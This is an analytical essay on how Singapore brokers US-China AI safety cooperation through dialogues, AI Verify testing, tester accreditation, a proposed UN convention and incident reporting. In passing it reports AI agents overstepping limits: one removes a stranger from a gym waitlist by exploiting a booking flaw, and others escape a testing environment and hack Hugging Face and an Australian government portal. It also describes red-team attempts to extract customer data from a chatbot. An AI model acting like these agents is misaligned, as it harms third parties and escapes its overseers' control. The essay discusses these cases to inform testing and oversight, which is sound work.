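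They also identified a difficulty with inviting more countries. Of the ten countries that produced the most AI research, India was the only one apart from the United States and China that was not clearly an American ally. A long guest list can therefore look biased against China, so the host has to consider which countries it invites as well as how many.

The fifth mechanism is an agenda that neither power wrote. Guest and colleagues want participants to investigate questions together instead of bargaining, and suggest technical topics because these more often have right answers. They advise organisers to spend little time on military uses of AI because the topic encourages people to think in terms of winners and losers. The Brookings dialogue did the opposite and has lasted seven years, so this is not a firm rule. The advice suits Singapore's larger and more public meetings better than private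 talks between people who know one another well.

A neutral chair can also point out things that would sound like accusations from either side. Guest and colleagues retell a case from Peter Jones, a practitioner of track 2 diplomacy. Two groups were deadlocked because each believed its own side's politics were messy and the other's were orderly, so each expected the other to move first. Jones broke the deadlock by pointing out that both groups believed the same thing.

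### When a change of belief matters

Guest and colleagues describe a situation in which American and Chinese developers both neglect safety measures because neither expects the other to reciprocate. The example below uses invented numbers to show when a meeting could help. Two sides each decide whether to share their safety findings. The table gives one side's payoff, and the other side faces the same choice.

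| | The other side shares | The other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 4 | 0 |
| Hold back | 3 | 3 |

Let *p* be this side's estimate of the probability that the other will share. Sharing is then worth 4*p* on average, and holding back is worth 3 whatever happens, so sharing is better only if *p* is above 3/4.

Suppose *p* is 0.6 before a meeting. Sharing is worth 2.4, so this side holds back. If the meeting raises *p* to 0.8, sharing is worth 3.2, and this side shares. Its belief about the other side has changed, but its interests have not. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, both sides sharing and both holding back, and the second can persist even though both sides prefer the first.

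In the early rounds of the Brookings dialogue, the teams exchanged memos on how AI systems can fail. They did so because, as Meserole explained, if each side thinks the other doesn't understand these failures and so won't install safeguards, each has a reason to cut corners too. He thought the memos helped rebut people who argued for rushing military systems into use because the other side would be careless anyway.

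However, both sides have to change their beliefs, because if only one does, it shares alone and gets 0. This is a reason to publish a joint text after a meeting, which Guest and colleagues recommend that organisers consider. In a private conversation, one participant learns what another thinks, while a published text also lets each side know that the other has read it. A bad meeting could also reduce trust, lowering *p* from 0.8 to 0.6 and ending sharing that would otherwise have gone ahead.

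The payoffs for holding back could instead be 5 if the other side shares, because the side holding back uses the other's findings and reveals none of its own, and only 1 if both hold back.

| | The other side shares | The other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 4 | 0 |
| Hold back | 5 | 1 |

Holding back is now worth 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, which is always 1 more than sharing. At *p* = 0.6, holding back is worth 3.4 and sharing 2.4. At *p* = 0.8, the values are 4.2 and 3.2. Even complete confidence in the other side would not make sharing the better choice. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides hold back and get 1 each when they could have had 4. Dinners and glossaries do not help here unless they lead to a change in the payoffs.

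An enforceable agreement could change these payoffs, and so could the choice of topic. Suppose the two sides discuss only findings that a rival can't exploit much, so that taking without giving is worth 3.5 instead of 5. Holding back is then worth 1 + 2.5*p*, and sharing is better whenever *p* is above 2/3. A meeting that raises *p* from 0.6 to 0.8 would again make sharing the better choice. A host that chooses topics well can therefore make trust affect the decision to share when it otherwise wouldn't.

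### What rivals can safely share

The most systematic guide to that choice is *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025), from which the 2025 Singapore Consensus took its idea of areas of mutual interest. The paper weighs four areas of research against four dangers: joint work might make AI more powerful everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal other national secrets, or give a rival the chance to do deliberate harm.

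Bucknall and colleagues consider verification a good area for cooperation. It covers methods for checking a claim about an AI system or its hardware, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. A method that confirms such a claim does little to improve the model. They compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another fly over their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, so that each side knows in advance how much the other can see. Inspectors in a data centre might still learn how its security works, and a state that helps build a checking tool could hide a flaw in it and later use the flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find the flaws.

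They also favour work on shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights from theft. These protocols mostly consist of what all sides already know, so working on them reveals little. The main danger is political, since governments and companies have often used standards bodies to promote their own interests.

Shared infrastructure is a harder case because the risk depends on what is shared. Software for running tests, such as the British institute's Inspect or Singapore's Project Moonshot, reveals little about anyone's models. A jointly owned computing cluster is riskier because a participant could use it to develop something harmful as well as to run safety experiments.

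Evaluations, which test what a model can do, vary most in how risky they are to share. Two countries can compare tests for bias or false statements without much risk, but a serious test of a model's ability to attack computer networks may draw on knowledge of a country's own weak points. Testers also look for ways to get the best performance out of a model, and these methods can improve the product. For example, telling models to "think step by step" raised their scores on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their systems.

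Bucknall and colleagues assessed the risks of working together in each area and left the benefits for later research, so their ranking doesn't establish that the safest topics are the most useful. They also do not advise rivals to avoid the two harder areas.

Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, distinguish leaks about how to build more capable systems from leaks about how capable a country's systems already are. A participant can cause the second kind merely by mentioning what a company is investing in. For technical discussion, they suggest safety methods that add little to a model's power, such as detecting when a system behaves abnormally or keeping several systems safe when they interact. Training a model on human ratings of its answers is a poor candidate because it makes the model more useful as well as safer. Guest and Williams also report that formal models of technology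 races give conflicting results on whether the race becomes more dangerous when rivals know more about each other's progress. Openness about capabilities therefore does not always reduce the danger, so a host has reason to keep the discussion on risks and methods.

Much of this exchange does not need a host. China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-author. A government host can help more with protocols, which need companies and public bodies as well as academics. Bucknall and colleagues also distinguish "coordination", in which parties recognise shared views and pursue common goals separately, from "collaboration", in which they do the work together. By these definitions, the Singapore research agenda is coordination, though writing it was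 a small collaboration.

### What a host government adds

Chinese and Western scientists were already meeting without Singapore. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) began near Oxford in October 2023, 18 months before the first Singapore exchange. Later meetings took place in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Zhang Ya-Qin and Andrew Yao convened the first meeting. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that takes no money from AI companies, runs the series. Fynn Heide, one of the forum's founders, co-wrote the 2023 study of good practice.

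Singapore drew heavily on this network. Six of the eight members of its 2025 planning committee had signed at least one IDAIS statement. Two people from Singapore's AI bodies, Ong Chen Hui of IMDA and Lam Kwok-Yan of the AI safety institute, had signed the Venice statement in September 2024. Singapore could therefore build on an existing relationship between the leading American and Chinese safety scientists.

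The private dialogues have also called for stronger measures than the Singapore meeting did. In Beijing, the scientists proposed banning the development of AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice, they called AI safety a "global public good" and asked for international bodies to prepare for emergencies. In Shanghai, they called for mandatory safety evaluations and red lines that others could verify. A few dozen people who broadly agree can sign such a text more easily than employees of competing companies and government institutes. The scientists also took their proposals to senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, gaining more direct access than a meeting on Sentosa provides.

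A host government's main advantage is the range of people it can bring in. Few IDAIS signatories came from American frontier companies, but five of those companies sent people to both Singapore exchanges, as did several national AI safety institutes. A ministry can also supply permanent staff and a route into official forums. Founders Pledge considers that route essential because a dialogue affects policy only if what participants learn reaches policymakers. It also recommends funders from neutral countries, so that neither side mistakes the meeting for an influence operation.

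Supporters of dialogue disagree about how many countries should take part. Meserole argued for starting with the United States and China alone, because constructive norms on nuclear weapons had first emerged between two powers and then spread. Guest and colleagues lean towards a wider group, which makes a meeting feel less like a contest, although they accept that agreement becomes harder. The better choice probably depends on the subject. Two small teams can discuss military accidents in confidence. Singapore's format suits work on research agendas and incident standards, which are of little use unless many developers and governments adopt them.

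That format also gives up some privacy. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams chose to work discreetly, partly to help their governments gain the confidence to talk officially, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Singapore publishes its contributors' names and the agreed text. Some people will speak less freely as a result, and others may not come, but developers and officials who did not attend can see which dangers scientists in both countries take seriously.

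## The case for earning influence through testing and research

A host has influence only while both powers accept its invitations. Technical work depends less on diplomacy, because a company in San Francisco or Shanghai can run a good test whether or not the two governments are talking. At the second exchange, in May 2026, Josephine Teo said that a country like Singapore cannot outspend the biggest investors in AI and may never control the frontier. But it can help, Teo said, to deploy AI in ways that people trust, govern and secure it, use it in public services, and test it under the real conditions of a busy city.

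In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, Teo (2026) drew a comparison with Singapore's airport, pointing out that the country owns no aircraft technology but could not run a busy air hub without concerning itself with aircraft manufacturing, maintenance and air traffic control. A country that mainly uses AI can likewise learn things that developers may not know, such as how a model behaves in a hospital or a bank.

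Supporters also hope to gain influence by moving early. In November 2024, Teo said that global discussions take longer, so Singapore acts when it can and hopes to provide "a useful reference point", according to GovInsider's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts*. In *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026*, Teo (2026) said that international rules will take time to form and that Singapore has meanwhile begun to "spread and shape expectations". If companies use Singapore's tests, their experience improves the guidance, which can then enter standards that companies elsewhere follow. Singapore is already helping to write ISO/IEC 42119-8, which its government describes as the first global standard for testing generative AI.

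None of this requires Washington and Beijing to regulate AI in the same way. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, made that point at a forum on China in September (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). He said countries with different rules could still agree on subjects including evaluation and incident reporting.

### How AI Verify works

IMDA and Singapore's data protection commission launched a trial version of AI Verify in May 2022 for "traditional" AI, meaning systems that sort or score things such as loan applications. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, they published the source code in June 2023, and an update in May 2025 covered generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. They had consulted companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Singapore Airlines.

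A company works through eleven principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and inclusive growth. The foundation's online version divides these into 106 checks, of which 17 concern safety and only one concerns explainability.

Each check in the *AI Verify Testing Framework* has an outcome, a process for achieving it, and the evidence that would show the company followed the process. The company answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and can add an explanation. For example, one outcome under transparency is that end users hear about incidents. The process is to have a procedure for telling them, and the evidence is a communication plan. Much of the evidence consists of documents like this, which are better at showing that a company has a procedure than that the procedure works.

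Technical tests can show how an AI system behaves. To test traditional AI, a company loads its model and test data into the AI Verify software, which examines the model's answers but not its internal workings. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) lists tests for fairness, explainability and robustness. For a loan model, a fairness test could compare how often it wrongly rejects men and women, and an explainability test could estimate how much weight it gives to income. A robustness test could show whether small changes in the data alter its decisions.

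The AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works* advises users to start with the report they want. They pick a template or arrange charts on blank pages, and that choice determines which tests and checks they need. The report might include a bar chart of fairness scores and a summary of how far the system meets the safety criteria. A company that designs its own pages could leave out an unflattering result, so readers should check whether it used a standard template.

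An AI Verify report does not certify that a system is safe. During the tool's pilot, the law firm Pinsent Masons warned that a system tested with it might still be risky, biased or insecure. A company may also have done all the testing of its own system, since the framework allows self-assessment as well as outside audits.

### A chatbot under test

Unlike a loan model, which gives one of a few possible answers, a chatbot can write almost anything. Singapore offers Project Moonshot, an open-source tool that combines benchmarking with red teaming to test chatbots and other applications of large language models. In benchmarking, testers give the system a fixed set of prompts and score its replies, which makes it easy to compare versions. Red teamers try to make the system fail, which can reveal weaknesses that nobody thought to include in the benchmark.

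Suppose a company based in Singapore, Lantern Travel, sells flights and hotel rooms in Singapore, the United States and China. Its chatbot runs on a model rented from an outside developer and answers questions about bookings and refunds. Lantern's staff first write down what the chatbot is for and how it could do harm. For example, it might promise a refund the company doesn't owe or show one customer another's itinerary.

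They also label the chat window to tell users they are talking to a machine. AI Verify suggests questionnaires as one way to check whether people understand such a notice. Lantern questions 50 test users, finds that six thought a person had checked the replies, and rewrites the label.

The benchmark consists of 500 questions about refunds, each with a known answer. The chatbot gets 470 right, or 94 per cent, but 24 of its 30 mistakes promise money that Lantern doesn't owe. AI Verify sets no pass mark for such a test, so Lantern's product managers and risk staff have to decide whether the score is acceptable. Another company could get the same result and make the opposite decision.

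Red teamers then try 200 times to extract another customer's details and succeed three times. Lantern's engineers restrict the chatbot to the logged-in user's records and send all refund decisions to a human. The red teamers make 200 more attempts, and all of them fail.

If the chatbot still leaked data on 1.5 per cent of attempts, the chance of seeing no leak in 200 independent attempts would be 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Lantern can therefore be fairly confident that the leak rate is below 1.5 per cent, but not that it is zero, and a determined attacker can try thousands of times. The results also apply only to the version tested, so Lantern has to test again when the developer updates the underlying model.

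### Outside testers

Customers and business partners have little reason to rely on a company's assessment of itself. According to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*, Teo announced the Global AI Assurance Pilot at the Paris summit in February 2025. The pilot would bring in outside testers and help create a market for their services. By May, the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA had paired 17 companies that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms from around the world. More than 100 people from over 30 organisations took part, according to the AI Verify Foundation (2025).

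The organisers concluded that testing still needed human experts at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting results, according to EDB, Singapore's investment promotion agency. In the fictional Lantern case, for example, software could count the chatbot's wrong answers, but a person had to notice that most of them cost money. IMDA and the foundation put the pilot's lessons into a voluntary starter kit for testing language model applications. Singapore finalised the kit in 2026.

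The Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a permanent scheme, followed the pilot. By May 2026 it had tested 30 applications in 14 sectors. Thirty is enough for testers to learn which methods work, but too few to estimate how often AI applications fail, especially because the companies volunteered.

After the pilot, companies still struggled to identify capable AI testing firms because there was no clear definition of a qualified one, EDB (2026) explained. The foundation therefore set up a scheme to accredit testers, which Teo announced at the second exchange. Accreditation depends on a firm's technical skill, track record, finances and capacity, and firms are also expected to commit to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months.

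IMDA named the first five firms in October 2026: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) quotes IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, as saying that accreditation covers specific skills and does not mean that a firm can test every type of AI system. If Lantern hired a firm accredited only for testing factual accuracy, it could not judge from the accreditation how well the firm finds data leaks.

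The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* says that an accredited firm's test does not guarantee that a system is safe. The test does not cover later changes to the system or risks that arise when it connects to other software. The client remains responsible for deciding which risks to accept.

### The limits of voluntary testing

AI Verify is voluntary, and the companies with the most to hide have the least reason to use it. *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, September 2026) describes Singapore as relying on voluntary frameworks and sector-specific rules. Teo's airport comparison is weakest here, because AI Verify gives nobody the power to withdraw an unsafe chatbot as a regulator would ground an unsafe plane.

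In February, Teo herself gave an argument for compulsory tests. She said that a family that buys a sofa from IKEA relies on the company to have tested it, and that people who use AI likewise can't reasonably be expected to impose safety conditions on its makers. She concluded that governments must work out where requirements should be mandatory. But she also warned that a poorly targeted rule leads citizens to believe it protects them when it doesn't.

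The government tries voluntary guidance first and legislates where it sees a clear need. In 2025 it passed a law requiring online services to remove harmful content, including AI-generated images, once they are told about it. In its May 2026 strategy, it promised to assess whether Singapore needs a general AI law. Starting with voluntary guidance makes sense while testing methods are immature, because a compulsory test that measures the wrong thing could be worse than no test.

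Voluntary tools also have a diplomatic advantage for a country between two powers. An American or Chinese company can adopt part of AI Verify without its government accepting a foreign rule. The company can also stop using it at any time, so the influence Singapore gains this way lasts only as long as the tools remain useful.

### Matching frameworks with the United States and China

Singapore has tried to make its tests more useful abroad through crosswalks, documents that match the requirements of one governance framework to those of another. In October 2023, IMDA and NIST, the American standards agency, published the first crosswalk between AI Verify and NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* describes the crosswalk's purpose as showing how a company that has adopted one framework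 can use it to meet the criteria of the other.

A second crosswalk, NIST (2025), covers generative AI and matches more than 200 of NIST's recommended actions to AI Verify. One of these, MP-3.4-001, matches the check that led Lantern to question its test users.

| | NIST action MP-3.4-001 | AI Verify check 1.1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company should do | Evaluate whether operators and users understand where content came from | Use labels or disclaimers so that users know they are dealing with AI and understand where content came from |
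| What Lantern could show | The questionnaire results | The label and the questionnaire results |

Lantern can file the same questionnaire under both frameworks, but the two match only partly. NIST's action concerns what people understand, while AI Verify also calls for a label or similar device. A company that relied on the crosswalk without reading both texts could miss the difference.

Other matches are much looser. A single AI Verify check on accountability is matched to 19 NIST actions. The 2023 crosswalk (NIST, 2023) matches one broad American requirement, that policies for managing AI risk be in place, transparent and effective, to checks under eight AI Verify principles. A company can use such broad matches to find the relevant sections, but not to work out what would satisfy an American customer.

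Singapore also did more of the work on the 2025 mapping than the word "crosswalk" might suggest. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists Singapore and IMDA as the mapping's provider. NIST staff check that submissions meet the agency's posting requirements before publishing them, but a listing does not mean that the US government endorses AI Verify or would accept a report from it.

The Chinese mapping came later. On 21 November 2026, Yew reported that IMDA and CAICT, the Chinese state research academy, had finished mapping their AI governance frameworks, and that this could help companies in both markets avoid duplicating compliance work. Prime Minister Wong and the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, welcomed the exercise when they met that day.

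Three days earlier, IMDA had also met China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, in Beijing. The two sides discussed policy, standards and safety risks and agreed to deepen cooperation, according to the regulator's one-paragraph notice, *中国—新加坡人工智能治理交流会议在京举行* (2026). No public text of the mapping with CAICT has been found, so outsiders can't yet judge how close its matches are.

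Suppose that a company, Lantern, needs 100 pieces of evidence for Singapore and 100 for China, and that 60 of the requirements match fully. It then needs 140 pieces instead of 200, a saving of 30 per cent. If half of those 60 matches are only partial and need extra work, the saving falls to 15 per cent.

China's rules, unlike AI Verify, are often binding. Chee lists data legality, content labelling and the protection of minors among their main subjects. The Cyberspace Administration oversees the rules, and CAICT, which did the mapping, is not part of it. Nothing announced so far would let Lantern give the regulator an AI Verify report in place of the documents that Chinese law requires.

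AI Verify now has mappings to an American framework and a Chinese one, but someone would still have to compare the American and Chinese texts directly, because items that each partly match AI Verify may not match each other. For example, NIST's action on the origin of content matches AI Verify's check on labels, and that check might in turn match a Chinese rule on labelling. But the American action is about whether users understand the label, and a company could obey the Chinese rule by marking every image without finding that out.

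Even a close match does not mean that the two governments fear the same things. Both may want companies to test for harmful output, but in China harmful output includes some political speech that American law protects. A detailed crosswalk could expose such differences, as the parallel American and Chinese glossaries did, but only if it records the gaps as well as the matches and people outside the two agencies can read it.

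### The safety institute and frontier models

The government also pays for research. In 2022 it founded the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University with S$50 million, and in 2024 it made the centre Singapore's AI safety institute. The centre also works on privacy and secure data sharing, so the S$50 million does not show how much is spent on AI safety. Separate figures for the institute's budget and staff are hard to find. The institute researches four areas: testing and evaluation, the safe design and deployment of models, content assurance (which includes detecting AI-generated material), and governance. It also takes part in joint tests with institutes in other countries.

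Some of this work reaches companies through IMDA. In October 2026 IMDA released a starter kit for testing AI agents. It drew on the institute's work and on advice from more than 20 companies and testing firms, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Users identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and activity logs, then keep monitoring and retesting the agent.

The kit covers how an agent reached its result as well as the result itself. Ng cited a case in which someone in Australia told an agent to book a gym class (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety and reliability*). The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the agent had secured a place could have missed this.

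Most of Singapore's tools are for applications like this one, while many safety researchers worry more about the frontier models underneath. Lantern can test whether its chatbot invents refunds, because that depends partly on the company's own data and instructions. It lacks the experts and access to test whether the model it rents could help someone attack a power grid. AI Verify does tell companies to consider such misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, before they deploy a system. But a customer like Lantern has to rely on the model's developer for most of the answer.

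Some of the most serious recent failures also happened before any customer was involved. According to Chee, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped their testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a large repository of AI software, to complete a task. Anthropic, Meta and Google soon reported that their own agents had hacked other organisations. A toolkit for companies that deploy agents does little about accidents inside a developer's laboratory.

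Supporters can answer that most people use frontier models through applications, and that failures in hospitals and banks deserve attention too. Singapore has also begun to work directly with developers. *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership*, a June report by CNA, describes one example.

The institute can examine China's many open-weight models in depth without permission, but it needs the developer's consent to look inside most leading American models or to test them before release. Without that consent, it can still send them prompts as any customer can.

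## The case for small states pressing together for common rules

Supporters of collective pressure want small states to ask together for access to closed models, so that granting access becomes a rule for every developer rather than a favour to one institute. Singapore already convenes a group at the United Nations that it could use to organise these states.

### The Forum of Small States

Singapore founded the Forum of Small States in 1992 as an informal group for countries with fewer than about ten million people. Teo (2026), in *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*, put its membership at about 108, or 56 per cent of the UN's 193 members. These states would have a majority in the General Assembly if they voted as a bloc, but they don't, and most Assembly resolutions are not binding. The forum is more useful as a network. Its members include Trinidad and Tobago, whose diplomat Dennis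 Francis became president of the Assembly in 2023, which Balakrishnan (2023) welcomed in *Building a Future-Proof United Nations and Multilateral System*.

The forum's work on AI has been practical. In 2024 Singapore and Rwanda led the writing of an *AI Playbook for Small States*, which collects members' experience of adopting AI with few specialists and little money. It helps ministries use AI but puts no pressure on the companies that make it. The Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *National Statement at the Summit of the Future in New York* (2024) also welcomed the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. The compact led to a UN scientific panel on AI, which Teo praised in February 2026. She argued that AI governance was splitting into too many separate initiatives, and that the UN had the legitimacy and broad membership to connect them.

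Small states don't all want the same thing from that process. In The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026), Bahamian minister Sebastian Bastian called for small island states to have a part in global AI initiatives from the outset, but warned that access to the technology means little without the capacity to use and sustain it. A government with that worry may care more about training and computing power than about how OpenAI tests its next model.

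### Why ask together

At a meeting in New Delhi in February, Teo conceded that smaller states cannot dictate the rules for AI made elsewhere, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Eileen Donahoe, a former American diplomat, argued at the same session that middle powers and developing countries could still shape those rules by pooling their resources and market influence.

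An example with invented numbers shows how pooling could work. A developer makes a profit of $20 million a year in each of ten small countries. Giving outside evaluators proper access to its models would cost it $50 million a year. If only one country demands that access, the developer is better off leaving. If all ten demand it and accept the same evaluators, the developer is better off complying, because the cost is still $50 million but leaving all ten would lose it $200 million.

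If seven of the ten countries leave the coalition, the remaining markets are still worth $60 million to the developer, which covers the $50 million cost of an inspection. If an eighth leaves, the remaining $40 million does not. The developer therefore has a reason to offer individual governments early access or a new office if they drop the demand. Shared evaluators matter as much as the number of countries, because ten separate inspections at $50 million each would cost more than the ten markets are worth.

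### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, during the annual UN General Assembly in New York, Norway and Finland published a statement that Prime Minister Wong had signed. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) sets out the signatories' three demands.

The first is for companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. The second is for governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. That last request addresses Bastian's concern. The third is for UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene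 states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The original signatories were leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, plus the president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, and the statement remains open to others. Neither the United States nor China signed, nor did Britain, France, India or Japan. Singapore was the only Southeast Asian country on the original list. Half of the 20 countries have fewer than ten million people, but the rest include Germany, Canada and South Africa, so this was a coalition of small and middle-sized states.

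The Call is weaker than its description in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026), which said the signatories were calling for binding government oversight in place of corporate self-regulation. The word "mandatory" appears in a request to companies, and no government promises to pass a law. The signatories ask states only to "explore" the new institution. Even so, Wong endorsed more than the scientists on Sentosa had in the Singapore Consensus, which sets no thresholds. The Call assumes that someone will set them and that governments will meet when a model crosses one.

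Singapore had asked for much less a year earlier, when Balakrishnan told the General Assembly in 2025 that AI could help the UN's work but needed "guardrails" (United Nations, 2025). In the year between, AI agents began to break into real systems. Lee noted that one of OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian government portal for health statistics. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, signed the Call.

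### How a framework convention works

On 26 September Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that states should examine every option, including a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. He had raised the idea more tentatively the day before at the Asia Society in New York, asking, "Do we need a UN convention on AI?" IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026) treated this as a call for talks. Balakrishnan was offering an idea for discussion, not a draft treaty. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, made a similar appeal at the same Assembly.

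Balakrishnan does not want to stop AI development, and he told the Assembly that it was too late to do so, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies. He differs from campaigners such as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who had argued in New Delhi for a slowdown. Balakrishnan compared AI to a fast car, which needs good brakes and traffic lights that drivers in New York and Beijing understand in the same way.

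A framework convention is a treaty that settles principles and institutions first and leaves the hard obligations for later agreements, usually called protocols. States can join the convention without accepting every protocol. This lets governments start meeting and exchanging information before they agree on the obligations.

Garekar gives the example of the UN climate convention of 1992, which almost every country joined. They accepted the common aim of stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that avoids dangerous interference with the climate, and agreed to report their emissions and meet regularly. The convention set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added them for industrialised countries, which agreed to cut emissions by an average of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels. The protocol took effect in 2005, but the United States never ratified it, and China, as a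 developing country, had no target. The Paris Agreement of 2015 instead let each country choose its own target.

An AI convention could begin the same way. States might first agree that people must remain in control of AI systems, name an office in each country to receive warnings, and hold a yearly conference. A first protocol could then cover incident reports, and a later one could require tests before release. A government that objected to outside testing could still join the convention and the first protocol.

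The climate case also shows the drawbacks of this flexibility. The convention's first binding limits took effect thirteen years after its adoption, and they did not bind the two largest emitters. That is slow for AI, where the Singapore Consensus needed rewriting after little more than a year. But framework conventions can work faster. Governments adopted one on the ozone layer in 1985 and followed it in 1987 with the Montreal Protocol, which limited ozone-depleting chemicals. Only a few companies made most of those chemicals, and the United States, home of the largest, pushed for the limits. Few companies make frontier AI too, but without American support an AI convention is more likely to move as slowly as the climate one.

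Balakrishnan also suggested that AI might need a new international institution, and named two models. The International Telecommunication Union sets technical standards for communications networks. The International Atomic Energy Agency also sets safety standards, and its inspectors visit nuclear sites to check that states are keeping their promises. American and Chinese officials would probably accept a body that only sets standards much more easily than one that also inspects, and Balakrishnan spoke mainly of common technical standards.

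### What AI could borrow from aviation

Wong's own proposal a month later was smaller and easier to start. On 28 October, he told an online meeting of leaders, hosted by Norway and Finland, that interested countries should run a pilot for sharing reports of AI incidents. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) quotes him as saying that users of AI "encounter serious failures or near misses" that reveal risks even when nobody is harmed. Most of what is known about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, and he wanted to add evidence from users.

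He took the idea from aviation, which has two main kinds of reporting. International rules require the country where an accident or serious incident happens to investigate it. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built can take part, as can the operator's country. The investigators' only purpose is to prevent a repeat, and they leave assigning blame to others.

The second kind covers near misses, and a 1974 accident shows why it exists. A TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

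The American aviation regulator responded by setting up a confidential reporting system in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, look for patterns and send out warnings. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, so people have a reason to admit mistakes that nobody else would have discovered.

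Much of this could carry over to AI. Lantern Travel, the fictional company with the booking chatbot, might replace it with an agent that can issue refunds. The agent tries to send 40 refunds to the wrong accounts, and an employee stops the payments. Nobody loses money, so no law obliges Lantern to tell anyone. Under a scheme like Wong's, Lantern could report the model's name and version, the task, the tools the agent had, what it tried to do and how the employee caught it. A Singapore agency could remove Lantern's name and pass the report to its partners abroad. A Norwegian travel firm using the same model could then check its own agent before it made the same mistake.

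Wong has not decided on such details. As a first step, he suggested that participants agree on categories of incident and on what information to share, then look for secure ways to exchange it. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) adds that participation would be voluntary and that the exchange would respect security and commercial interests. Small groups of countries would lead particular tasks. The pilot could build on the common framework for reporting AI incidents that the OECD has been developing. The OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, told the New Delhi meeting that coordinated transparency and incident reporting were the most important infrastructure to build for frontier AI.

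Other parts of the aviation system would be harder to copy. Aircraft types change slowly, while a developer can replace a model within weeks and make old reports irrelevant. A description of how someone got past a model's safeguards can help the next attacker, so some reports would have to stay secret until the developer had fixed the problem. The developer often holds the only complete record of what the model did, and a voluntary scheme can't force the developer to share it. Singapore could promise not to penalise companies that report their own mistakes, but it couldn't make that promise for American or Chinese regulators.

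Voluntary reports are also a poor measure of how common a failure is. If Singapore received 40 reports and Norway 10, Singapore might have more accidents, more users or more honest companies. The reports would still help identify kinds of failure nobody had thought to test for.

Singapore had made a more urgent request two weeks before Wong spoke. *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack* (Chee, 2026) reports that Senior Minister K. Shanmugam said governments needed details of incidents in real time from firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon. *Singapore International Cyber Week* (Ng, 2026) reports that Singapore and other countries had privately put such requests to OpenAI and Anthropic at a cybersecurity conference in the city. A single reporting scheme would struggle to serve both a government under attack, which needs a warning within hours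 even if it is incomplete, and investigators trying to learn from a failure, who need a fuller account and can wait for it.

Norway and Finland said after the October meeting that experts from interested countries would continue the discussion. They gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted Wong's pilot.

### Can a host also campaign?

A state that campaigns for oversight of frontier developers takes a side on a question that divides the people it hosts. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. China favours a leading role for the UN and has proposed an international AI organisation of its own. When Singapore argues for a UN convention and a new institution, it is closer to Beijing's stated position than to Washington's.

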